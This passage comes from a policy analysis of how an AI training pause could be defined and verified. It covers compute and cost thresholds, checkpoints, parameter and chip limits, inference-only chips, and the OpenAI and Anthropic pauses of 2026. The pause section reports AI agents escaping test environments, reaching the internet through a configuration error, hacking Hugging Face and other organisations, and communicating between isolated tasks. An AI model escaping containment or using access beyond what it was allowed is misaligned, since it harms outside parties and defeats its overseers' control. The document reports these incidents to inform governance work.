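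Separating the final run from everything else is the hardest part. A company could describe the first 100 days of pretraining as an experiment and declare only the remaining 46 as the final run. At $1.42 per hour, that would reduce the declared cost from about $500 million to $157 million. The verifier could detect this by checking whether the final run began with random parameters or with the experiment's last checkpoint, but that requires the same access to code and checkpoints that a lineage ledger requires.

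Cost is easier to check than FLOP in that the verifier doesn't need to know the utilisation or the number format. A limit in H100-hours would keep this advantage and avoid arguments about prices. It would still allow more training as utilisation improved, and it would need an agreed conversion for other chips. For a six-month pause, it seems better than a limit in dollars.

The original RAISE Act also had a cost threshold of $5 million for models distilled from a frontier model. At the institute's price, $5 million buys 5×10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the main threshold. But the act's duties applied only to a developer that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that only distilled other companies' models could have trained nineteen of them at just over $5 million each without becoming subject to those duties.

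### Revenue as a substitute for cost

New York replaced its cost threshold with California's revenue threshold, which is much simpler to check because companies already calculate their annual revenue and accountants often audit it. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a corporate group to avoid the law by placing its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

SB 53's revenue threshold is meant to limit the heavier duties to companies that can afford them. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' objections, according to a later committee analysis by the California State Assembly. This may be a reasonable way to protect smaller companies from paperwork, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to what it is training.

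A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers could pay for the example developer's pretraining run several times over. Because it has no revenue, it wouldn't count as a large developer in any of the three states, and under a pause with the same test it could keep training while its established rivals stopped. The laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in March doesn't become a large developer until the following January. That nine-month delay is almost twice as long as the example developer needs for its new pretraining run.

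## Whether training from an existing checkpoint counts

The example developer's continued pretraining and reinforcement learning both start from a model that took 3×10^26 FLOP to train. A pause can count only the new compute, count the earlier compute too, set a lower limit for training on existing models, or forbid changes to large models altogether. Whether the two activities are legal can depend on this choice, even if the main compute threshold stays the same.

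### Why a checkpoint is a head start

Continued pretraining differs from pretraining only in its starting point. A network with random parameters has to learn spelling, grammar and common facts before it can learn anything harder, but a checkpoint of a finished model already contains them.

The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, usually shrinks towards the end of pretraining so that the model settles. To train the model much further, engineers raise the rate again and lower it a second time, rather than just continuing the old training program. This can undo some of the model's earlier training, so they often mix some of the old data with the new.

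The example developer's continued pretraining brings the total compute behind its model to 3.5×10^26 FLOP. Training a new model to the same total would take seven times as much new compute, and 102 days instead of 15. By the relation Pistillo and Villalobos used for their 15% rule, continued pretraining would lower the finished model's prediction error by about 2.3%, while the new pretraining run of 5×10^26 FLOP would end with an error about 7.4% lower than the finished model's. Continued pretraining would therefore achieve almost a third of the improvement with a tenth of the new compute.

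These estimates assume that the data and methods stay the same and that a resumed run works as well as an uninterrupted one. The gain can also be much larger. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that drastically improved a model with 0.1% to 1% of its pretraining compute, which would be only 3×10^23 to 3×10^24 FLOP for the example developer's finished model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that the effect of post-training compute on performance is much less certain than that of pretraining compute. Nobody can therefore know how much capability a given limit on new compute allows.

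### Four rules applied to the same two activities

The table shows how each rule would treat the two activities if the developer carried out only one of them.

| Rule | (b) Continued pretraining | (d) Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Count only new compute, cap of 10^26 FLOP | Allowed, at 5×10^25 | Allowed, at 3×10^25 |
| Add inherited compute, cap of 10^26 FLOP | Forbidden, at 3.5×10^26 | Forbidden, at 3.3×10^26 |
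| Add inherited compute, cap of 10^27 FLOP | Allowed, at 3.5×10^26 | Allowed, at 3.3×10^26 |
| Separate cap of 10^23 FLOP for existing models | Forbidden, 500 times over | Forbidden, 300 times over |
| No updates to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Counting only new compute favours whoever has the best model when the pause begins. Suppose a rival with no model of its own also trains with 5×10^25 FLOP. Both have used the same share of the cap, but the example developer's model has had seven times as much total training compute. The rival may reasonably refuse to sign a pause on those terms.

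Counting inherited compute removes this advantage, but the effect depends heavily on the cap. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would rule out even one more step of training on the finished model. At 10^27, the developer could add another 7×10^26 FLOP, which is more than its entire plan calls for. Without knowing the cap, a negotiator can't tell whether counting old compute would stop further training of existing models or barely restrict it.

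California's SB 53 adds the compute from original and later training when applying its threshold of 10^26 operations. If a model had taken 8×10^25 FLOP to train, another 5×10^25 FLOP of continued pretraining would bring the total to 1.3×10^26, and the law would begin to apply.

The European Commission also adds up compute, at least for the company that made the model. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as beginning with its large pretraining run. Anything the provider or someone acting for it later does to the model counts as part of the same model, even after release. If the provider's first estimate is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life.

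A developer that starts a new model from existing parameters must also count the compute used to train those parameters. If the developer instead uses distillation to copy an existing model's behaviour, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train that teacher model. A pause with the same exclusion would push companies towards distillation.

### One third of the original compute

The Commission applies a different test when an independent company modifies someone else's model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

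For the example developer's model, a third of the original compute is 10^26 FLOP. An outside company that did the continued pretraining would use 17% of the original compute and would normally not become a provider. If it also did the reinforcement learning, its total would rise to 27%, and it would still normally not become one. The original developer would have to count the same work towards its own total, so the treatment depends on who does the training.

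The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. It says that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold, but that the number may grow. In its *General FAQ*, it adds that most fine-tuning won't create provider duties and that companies above the threshold need to document only their own changes, which limits the paperwork for small companies. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

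One third would work badly as the limit in a pause because it would allow the most additional training on the models that already had the most. A company could add 10^26 FLOP to the example developer's model but only 3.3×10^23 FLOP to one trained with 10^24. The Commission also compares "the modification" with the original model but doesn't explain how to treat several modifications in a row. Three companies could each add 30% of the original compute, pass the model along, and nearly double its training compute without any of them exceeding one third.

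If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines apply a stricter fallback threshold. For a model that poses systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. Both of the example developer's activities would exceed that. The fallback is one-thirtieth of the threshold for a company that knows the original figure, so disclosing a large model's training compute relaxes the rule for everyone who modifies it. A pause shouldn't become looser because a developer disclosed its training compute, though that may be acceptable for transparency duties.

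### The draft treaty's separate limit

Scher and colleagues cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP for each run on a pre-treaty model, whatever the method or data, so their rule doesn't require measuring the compute used in earlier training. The cap covers both the example developer's continued pretraining and its reinforcement learning, so the developer gains nothing by calling the pretraining something else. The cap also applies to new models once their pretraining ends.

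The institute gives detailed reasons for its thresholds of 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, but doesn't explain why the cap on post-training should be exactly 10^23. Because the cap is a fixed number, its strictness depends on the model:

| Existing model | 10^23 FLOP as a share of its training compute |
|---|---|
| Example developer's finished model, 3×10^26 | 0.03% |
| A model trained with 10^25 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3×10^24 | 3% |

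The share is smallest for the strongest models, which suits the purpose of a pause. If the example developer's model has 1 trillion parameters, a single run under the cap could train it on about 17 billion tokens, compared with 8.3 trillion in the planned continued pretraining. For models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less, however, the cap allows the whole range of 0.1% to 1% in which the method cited by Pistillo and Villalobos produced its gains. Developers have published the parameters of many models around this size, so the cap is weakest for the models that the most people could train further.

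California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The example developer's reinforcement learning uses exactly that much compute and, at the institute's price, costs about $30 million, so it would just have qualified. But this rule applied only to models the bill already covered. A developer could have first trained a model slightly below the main threshold, then argued that its later training didn't count. SB 53 prevents this by adding up the compute from all of a model's training.

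### Repeated runs just under the cap

The draft treaty's numerical cap would not by itself stop a developer from repeating small runs. The example developer could divide its continued pretraining into 505 runs of 9.9×10^22 FLOP, each starting from the previous run's checkpoint, and its reinforcement learning into 303 such runs. Every run would be below 10^23 FLOP, but the resulting models would have received all the planned training.

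The American and Chinese inspectors who must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP could still prevent this. They would see from the code and checkpoints that the next run continued the last one, and either side could refuse it. The protection therefore depends on the inspectors' judgement, and the two governments may judge differently.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version of the text published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives less protection. It has the same cap, but a reported run counts as approved if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it needs to, but extensions aren't automatic. A company that filed 505 reports at once would have a fair chance of getting some approved by default.

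Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval in either version. The example developer could split its continued pretraining into just over 5,000 such runs, each taking its cluster about four minutes. Inspectors monitoring the chips would notice two weeks of almost uninterrupted training and could argue that it was one run. The developer would answer that, under the draft's definition, each of the 5,000 computational processes was a separate run.

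The treaty would settle the matter if its cap of 10^23 FLOP applied to the total training of an existing model and its descendants since the treaty took effect, instead of to each run. The example developer would then use up its allowance in 42 minutes and couldn't renew it by restarting. This rule would still be hard to apply to published models, because thousands of people could each train their own copy up to the cap and some could combine the results.

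### Forbidding every update

The simplest rule to state is a complete freeze, under which nobody may change the parameters of a model above a certain size during the pause. Size could mean parameter count or, as in the earlier table, the compute used in training. No one has to count new FLOP, because any further training breaks the rule.

A freeze on updates should forbid training any parameters that a frozen model uses, including any added later, but permit compression of the existing ones. A common and inexpensive form of fine-tuning leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones that modify its calculations. A freeze that covered only the original parameters would allow this. Companies also often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs faster, which changes every number in the file without any training.

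If size means parameter count, a developer could also delete parameters to bring the model below the limit and then resume training. So the freeze has to cover any model derived from the original, as well as the original file.

Even under a perfect freeze, the company can make a model more useful by writing better instructions for it, connecting it to new tools or letting it compute for longer on each answer. The draft treaty's definition of frontier training methods excludes prompting and other techniques that don't change the parameters.

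### What the verifier has to know about the starting model

Each rule requires different records. A verifier may need to know which parameters a run started from, how much compute had been used to train them, and what training followed.

| Rule | Starting parameters | Compute already in them | Record of later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only new compute | Needed to detect split runs | Not needed | FLOP of every linked run |
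| Add inherited compute | Exact ancestors needed | Needed | FLOP of every later run |
| Separate limit for existing models | Whether the model predates the pause | Not needed | FLOP since the pause began |
| No updates to large models | Fingerprint of every frozen model | Needed only if it defines "large" | Evidence that no training took place |

Inherited compute is the hardest of these to check, because the training may have finished years before anyone installed a meter. For the example developer's finished model, the Commission's 30% margin of error is 9×10^25 FLOP, which is more than the compute for continued pretraining and reinforcement learning combined. Under a cap of 4×10^26 FLOP, the two together would bring the reported total to 3.8×10^26, but the true total could be as high as 4.7×10^26.

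Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing at the start on one figure for each existing model. The figure might be wrong, but the parties would argue about it only once, and later inspections could concentrate on new training. The draft treaty needs no such figure, because it only has to establish that a model is old. Not needing the figure makes a separate limit more practical between rivals who don't trust each other's records.

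To establish which models existed before the pause, a verifier could register a cryptographic fingerprint of every large model when the pause begins. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's parameter file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't reveal the parameters. Inspectors could later recalculate it to check that a company was still running the registered model. They would need access to the file, or trusted equipment that calculates the code where the file is stored.

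Catching an old model that a company presents as new takes more work. Companies would have a strong incentive to try this, because under the draft treaty they could train a relabelled model with up to 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^23. Inspectors can start by testing the first checkpoint. A network with random parameters gives every possible next token roughly the same probability, so a checkpoint that already predicts text well can't be a fresh start. But the company could show inspectors a random checkpoint that it never used. To connect that checkpoint to the finished model, inspectors would have to repeat the opening steps of the run and then sample later segments.

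The verifier could also compare the new model's parameters with the registered ones. Two models trained from different random parameters normally end up with little direct resemblance, while continued training often leaves the old values recognisable. A developer could hide the resemblance by rearranging the network without changing how it behaves. The comparison is also useless if the earlier model was never registered. Employees may again be the best source of evidence, since the people who started the run know which file they loaded.

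### Safety fixes and routine updates

The strongest argument for an exemption is that companies will keep running existing models during the pause and may need to repair them. Suppose users discover a way to make the example developer's model give detailed help with a biological weapon. Training it to refuse might need very little compute, but a complete freeze would forbid it. The company could instead filter requests and answers or withdraw the model, but filters sometimes fail, and withdrawal would cut off every customer. If the parameters are already public, neither withdrawal nor retraining would change the copies other people hold.

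Updates can also keep a model useful without obviously making it more dangerous. Without training on recent events and new software, a model's answers get worse over time, and companies may be more willing to accept a long pause if they can prevent this.

But bringing a model up to date usually means training it on recent broad data, which is continued pretraining. An exemption for "routine updates" could therefore cover the example developer's entire activity (b). Safety training is also hard to separate from training that improves capability. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably can both prevent harmful answers and make it better at long technical tasks. Inspectors would have to judge the training's purpose from the data and the scoring rules, and the company would know far more about both.

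The European Commission explains that a provider can't use its safety measures to avoid having a model classified as posing systemic risk, because the model still poses risks that the provider has to manage. A pause could likewise count safety training towards the limit, even when the training really is for safety.

A small allowance for any purpose avoids most of these disputes. The draft treaty already permits 10^22 FLOP without approval, enough to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on about 1.7 billion tokens. That is probably plenty for teaching it to refuse a newly discovered kind of request, but only one five-thousandth of the planned continued pretraining. The allowance would have to be a total for the whole pause. If it renewed every week, the developer could add 2.6×10^23 FLOP in six months, well over the cap on post-training. For a larger repair, the developer could apply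 to inspectors, who would test the model before and after. If the repair had made the model more capable, they would order the developer to restore the old checkpoint.

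## Limits on parameter count and cluster size

A freeze on large models has to define "large", and the simplest measure is the number of parameters. A developer can read it from the model file without arguing about utilisation, number formats or failed runs. But parameter count has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Other proposals instead limit the hardware that a developer may own or buy.

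### Why parameter count once tracked capability

Until about 2022, developers trained their largest language models on similar amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so models with more parameters usually took more compute to train. They also usually performed better.

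In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded that developers wasted compute when they enlarged models without increasing training tokens in equal proportion. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but scored more than seven percentage points higher on a broad set of exam questions. A cap of 100 billion parameters would therefore have banned Gopher but allowed Chinchilla, the stronger model.

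Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers have since used a much higher ratio, because a small model is cheaper to run for customers. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which is almost 870 tokens per parameter.

The example developer could respond to a cap in the same way. Suppose it planned a model with 1 trillion parameters and 83 trillion tokens, and a pause then limited models to 500 billion parameters. It could halve the parameters, double the tokens to about 167 trillion and still use 5×10^26 FLOP, though it might have to repeat text or generate more to reach that many tokens. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results predicts almost the same error for both versions, so the cap would change the model's design much more than its ability, although this applies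 the formula far beyond the range of their experiments.

### Two honest counts of one model

Mistral Large 4, a mixture-of-experts model from October 2026 by the French company Mistral AI, has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. The model is slightly over PauseAI's limit of 10^12 parameters if all its parameters count, but far below it if only those used for each token count.

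Counting total parameters is safer for a pause. If only active parameters counted, a developer could keep adding experts without ever reaching the cap, or lower the count by sending each token to fewer experts. But counting the total treats Mistral Large 4 the same as a model that uses all 1.05 trillion parameters for every token, even though that model would take 21 times as much compute to train on the same data. This would give developers a reason to abandon an efficient design.

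The EU's AI Act does not rely on parameter count or cluster size alone. Its Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission can use to decide that a model poses systemic risk, including the number of parameters, amount of data, training compute, kinds of input and output, test results and number of users. The Commission can therefore discount a misleading parameter count if other evidence contradicts it, which a ban based only on parameters would not allow.

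### What memory reveals

A model's parameters have to be in memory while it runs, so a verifier can estimate their number from the space they occupy. The table shows the figures for Mistral Large 4 on H100s with 80 GB of memory each.

| Number format | Memory for all parameters | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,100 GB | 27 |
| 8-bit | 1,050 GB | 14 |
| 4-bit | 525 GB | 7 |

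The verifier therefore has to know the number format. It also has to allow for duplicate copies of the model and for the intermediate results of customers' conversations, which share the same memory. The verifier mainly gets a ceiling on the total number of parameters. It doesn't learn the number of active parameters, because the chips normally hold every expert in memory, including those not used for a given token.

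Memory use can also help expose training. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, including the gradient and running averages of past gradients, compared with 2 bytes for running the model at 16 bits. Training all of Mistral Large 4 this way would take about 16,800 GB, the full memory of 210 H100s, not counting intermediate results. Fine-tuning that trains only a few added parameters needs much less memory, so it is harder to spot.

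The forum discussion *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests checking that the parameters on the chips match a model that is already trained. This would stop new training runs that start from random parameters. Repeating the check would also catch the example developer's continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, since both change the parameters. The verifier would still have to make sure that the remaining memory didn't hold a second model. Sixteen H100s running Mistral Large 4 in 8-bit format, for example, have 230 GB left over, enough to train a model with about 14 billion parameters. The verifier could fill the spare memory with random numbers and ask for them back. A chip that had used the space for something else couldn't return them.

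PauseAI's parameter limit covers only models with more than 1 trillion parameters, so if the example developer's finished model has exactly 1 trillion, the limit forbids none of the four planned activities. A cap of 500 billion would force the company to redesign its new pretraining run. It would also forbid the continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, unless the cap applied only to new models. The forty experiments would probably use smaller models and could go ahead.

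Few harmless projects train models this large. The main exception is recommendation systems, which choose products or advertisements. Their tables of numbers about users and items can hold trillions of parameters, although the systems use little compute for each recommendation. A parameter limit would have to exempt those tables or apply only to language models.

### A limit of sixteen chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits hardware as well as FLOP. It prohibits keeping a "covered chip cluster", meaning one with more than 16 H100-equivalents, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The definition also has criteria for the bandwidth between chips and for memory. The memory threshold is 1,280 GB, the combined memory of sixteen H100s.

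The memory criterion makes sense because some chips have more memory for their speed than others. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, 141 GB. If a cluster is covered whenever its memory exceeds 1,280 GB, ten H200s would be covered even though they have only about as much computing power as ten H100s. Bandwidth matters because an owner could otherwise split a large cluster among several rooms and call each part a separate cluster.

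The example developer's cluster is 6,250 times the limit. Under the draft, the company could keep the chips only in a monitored facility, where the limits on training FLOP would determine which of the four activities could continue. The limit on cluster size stops the company from avoiding those limits by training on other machines. On 16 H100s at 40% utilisation, even one of its experiments would take two and a half years, and the new pretraining run would take 2,500 years.

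Many small clusters together could still be dangerous. A thousand sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $500 million and, at 40% utilisation, reach 10^26 FLOP in six months. Slow links between the sites would probably lower utilisation, but researchers are developing training methods that need less communication. Barnett warns that untracked hardware makes such distributed training a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten note that chips are also easier to acquire outside an agreement, for example by theft during transport, when fewer are needed, though they find no cluster size at which chip tracking fundamentally stops working.

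The limit would affect many people who have no interest in frontier models. A university department with 24 H100s in one room (three eight-chip servers) would have to move them to a monitored facility or give some up. A hospital that wanted to run Mistral Large 4 on its own H100s in 16-bit format would need 27, although the 8-bit version would fit on 14. Scher and colleagues initially want inspectors to have continuous physical access to monitored chips, and acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. They hope tamper-resistant controls on the chips will later allow more uses with fewer inspections. Users who already rent from a large cloud provider would notice less, since the provider would deal with the inspectors.

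### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*:

1. Manufacturers stop producing chips that can train frontier models.
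2. They produce inference-only chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations needed for training.
3. Until there are enough of these, governments find and register the existing training-capable chips and verify that nobody uses them for forbidden training.

In a fourth step, governments phase out the old chips as production of the new ones increases, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an opinion article that Mint published in English. The article says the pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. In the interview, Holliday says "maybe 10 years", assuming that both the United States and China take part.

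The case for stopping production is that a pause otherwise gets easier to break every year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, even if everyone has complied until then. For example, a state that owns a million H100s might secretly divert 1% of them. At 40% utilisation, those 10,000 chips would take four years to complete a run like the example developer's new pretraining. If the state's stock tripled during the pause, 1% of it could finish the same run in 16 months. If the added chips could only run inference, the state could expand its AI services without shortening the original four years.

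Governments could probably enforce the production stop. ASML ships each of its most advanced lithography machines in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the machines depend on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a halt is feasible and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Barnett considers new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. He says this could change if, for example, a new manufacturing method didn't need huge factories, but he calls that speculative.

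The plan is weaker on existing chips. Fithian expects tax and sales records to reveal most of them, and estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be hard to disguise as other work. That comparison is fair for a new frontier model but not for improvements to an old one, since the example developer's continued pretraining would occupy 10,000 of its chips for less than five months. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that a pause might not last without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips.

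A production stop alone would forbid none of the example developer's four activities, because the company already has its 100,000 chips. During the first six months, any restriction on those activities would have to come from the rules for existing hardware, and the verifier would need the same evidence as under any other ban on training. The company would lose the means to carry out its plan only after the phase-out.

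### What "inference-only" has to exclude

Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so a chip designer can't remove the arithmetic that training uses without also disabling inference. The plan requires chips that people can't *practically* use to train new frontier models. A treaty would have to define "practically" with a number, such as the most training a chip may perform per hour or per unit of energy, and specify a test that inspectors could run on samples from the factory.

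The design of an inference-only chip matters because much of reinforcement learning is inference. If the chip accepted any set of parameters, the example developer could use it to generate the model's answers and leave only the updates to a small group of old chips. A stricter design permanently builds one approved model's architecture and parameters into the chip, so the chip can't run an updated version of the model. Model-specific chips already exist, but they have been commercially unattractive because developers often replace their best models. A pause would make them a better investment.

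Even the most tightly restricted chip could run an approved model that helps its users invent better training methods. Scher says that inspectors would have to make sure nobody uses a capable model for restricted research, and that they could be highly confident of this only if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters. If they failed, better methods could let people train stronger models on the old chips still in circulation, and the pause might not last ten years.

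The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* proposes a blunter measure, stopping all supply of new AI chips, on the grounds that a chip factory is much harder to hide than a data centre. That would avoid having to define an inference-only chip but would also prevent companies from serving more customers.

Some people reject both versions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). His reasons include the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the United States and China both want a pause, the concentrated supply chain is a good answer to the claim that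 it is infeasible, but it doesn't settle whether they should want one.

The hardwired pause restricts harmless users less than a sixteen-chip limit at first, but more later. People who only run approved models might get cheaper service from specialised chips. A weather service or a university that trains its own models could eventually do so only in what Eichengreen and colleagues call "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites with training-capable chips for declared research. They warn that the companies behind the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators intervene. If users found a dangerous flaw in a model built permanently into its chips, the company couldn't retrain it without replacing the hardware.

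## Pausing one stage of training: the company pauses of 2026

In their 2026 pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped a named activity, such as reinforcement learning or pretraining, for a time. Neither company set a limit on FLOP, parameters or chips. Employees can follow a rule like this without calculating anything. How much it stops depends on its wording and on what other training the company can do in the meantime.

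### OpenAI's two pauses

In a post of 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. In mid-July, an AI agent based on two OpenAI models had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company also had early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's internal rules call "Critical".

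OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also quotes the company saying that its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold" while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. Both restrictions applied to RL, so neither covered pretraining. Separately, much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI moved it to more secure computing environments.

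News reports blurred the distinction between stages of training. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report, calls the suspended run the biggest that OpenAI had ever planned, then explains that training runs feed models enormous amounts of text and images, a description of pretraining. A rival government that relied on this report would have been wrong about which activity OpenAI had stopped.

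A verifier also can't check whether a model is "intended for deployment." A developer could continue reinforcement learning on a model it calls experimental and decide later to release it.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time, the company halted training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. Tool use means letting a model run code, browse the web or operate other software. If "with tool use" applies only to inference, all training of those models had to stop. If it applies to all three activities, pretraining could continue, because a model doesn't use tools while it learns to predict text.

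The restart doesn't settle which reading is right. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as having "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, but the quote doesn't mention pretraining, which may never have stopped. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found ways to reach the internet and to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

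OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, training had been running again for 22 days, twice as long as the pause had lasted.

### Anthropic's two pauses

In late July, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations during tests. In a post of 31 August, it said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a practice setting, such as a simulated computer network, where a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Anthropic decided which environments were higher-risk. To check such a pause, a verifier would need a list of environments with agreed risk ratings, and that list would reveal a lot about how the company trains its models.

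On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a different kind of pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, but says companies need to slow down enough to develop it safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the central passage. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but postponed this until January, a delay of "at least six weeks". It wanted time to better protect the model's parameters against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

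Anthropic is continuing small-scale research and development, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If it isn't satisfied with its safety and security in January, it will extend the delay. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, many of them from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. This could slow the work that the pause still permits.

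The two companies chose different stages partly because they were responding to different dangers. In reinforcement learning, a model may run code and contact other systems, so pausing that stage makes sense after an escape. A model in pretraining only predicts text, but the run produces the parameters that a thief would want and the abilities that later stages build on. A pause to improve security can therefore reasonably target either stage, but a pause meant to stop models from becoming more capable has to cover both. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules aimed at the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

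### What outsiders could check

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Who decides when it ends | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned reinforcement-learning run, for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI, once it has more evidence of alignment | Almost nothing; the two weeks had ended before the announcement |
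| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, for several weeks | Other reinforcement learning | Anthropic | Nothing without a list of environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and inference with tool use for the most capable models, for 11 days | Work on less capable models | OpenAI, after repairing the flaws it found | Only OpenAI's own account, which gave the restart date three weeks late |
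| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Small-scale research; sales of existing models | Anthropic, after judging its progress in January | A securities filing that mentions the delay |

Even basic dates were hard to obtain. The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*, a Reuters report, says that OpenAI didn't reply to a question about when its two-week pause had begun.

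Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about Anthropic. It says that outsiders couldn't see the earlier schedule and won't be able to tell when the run begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the following weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

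The best outside evidence of the delay is Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, the S-1 of 26 October disclosed that Anthropic was holding back the pretraining of a new base model "for more than a month" to better protect its parameters from theft. The filing came five weeks before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the essay. A false statement in an S-1 also carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches, though otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts that the company did delay something.

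The filing is weaker evidence of how much difference the delay made. The passage appears among the risk factors, where companies warn investors about things that could hurt the business. A company probably has more to fear from its shareholders if it hides a costly delay there than if it exaggerates a small one. The quoted text also omits the original start date and the planned compute, and a document from October can't show how Anthropic used its chips in December.

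Anthropic could have made the pause easier to check by promising not to start any pretraining run above a stated number of FLOP before a stated date. Outsiders need to know the original plan to judge a delay, but not to check a fixed date. A company that wants credit for the delay itself could give an auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its training schedule every few months and reveal the schedule later. The fingerprint would prove that the company hadn't rewritten the schedule after announcing a pause, though the original schedule could still have included an unrealistically early date.

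The laws Amodei proposes would help with the other half of the problem. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that he wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model and each time they release one. If a regulator received each assessment on time, it would have a record of when pretraining began.

Anthropic has also suspended the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause on releases is much easier to check, because any customer can see whether a new model is on sale. But a company can keep training models it doesn't release.

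### The example developer under three wordings

The table shows how three of the pauses would apply to the example developer's plan, assuming that the developer intends to sell its finished model and that OpenAI's September halt covered all training of its most capable models.

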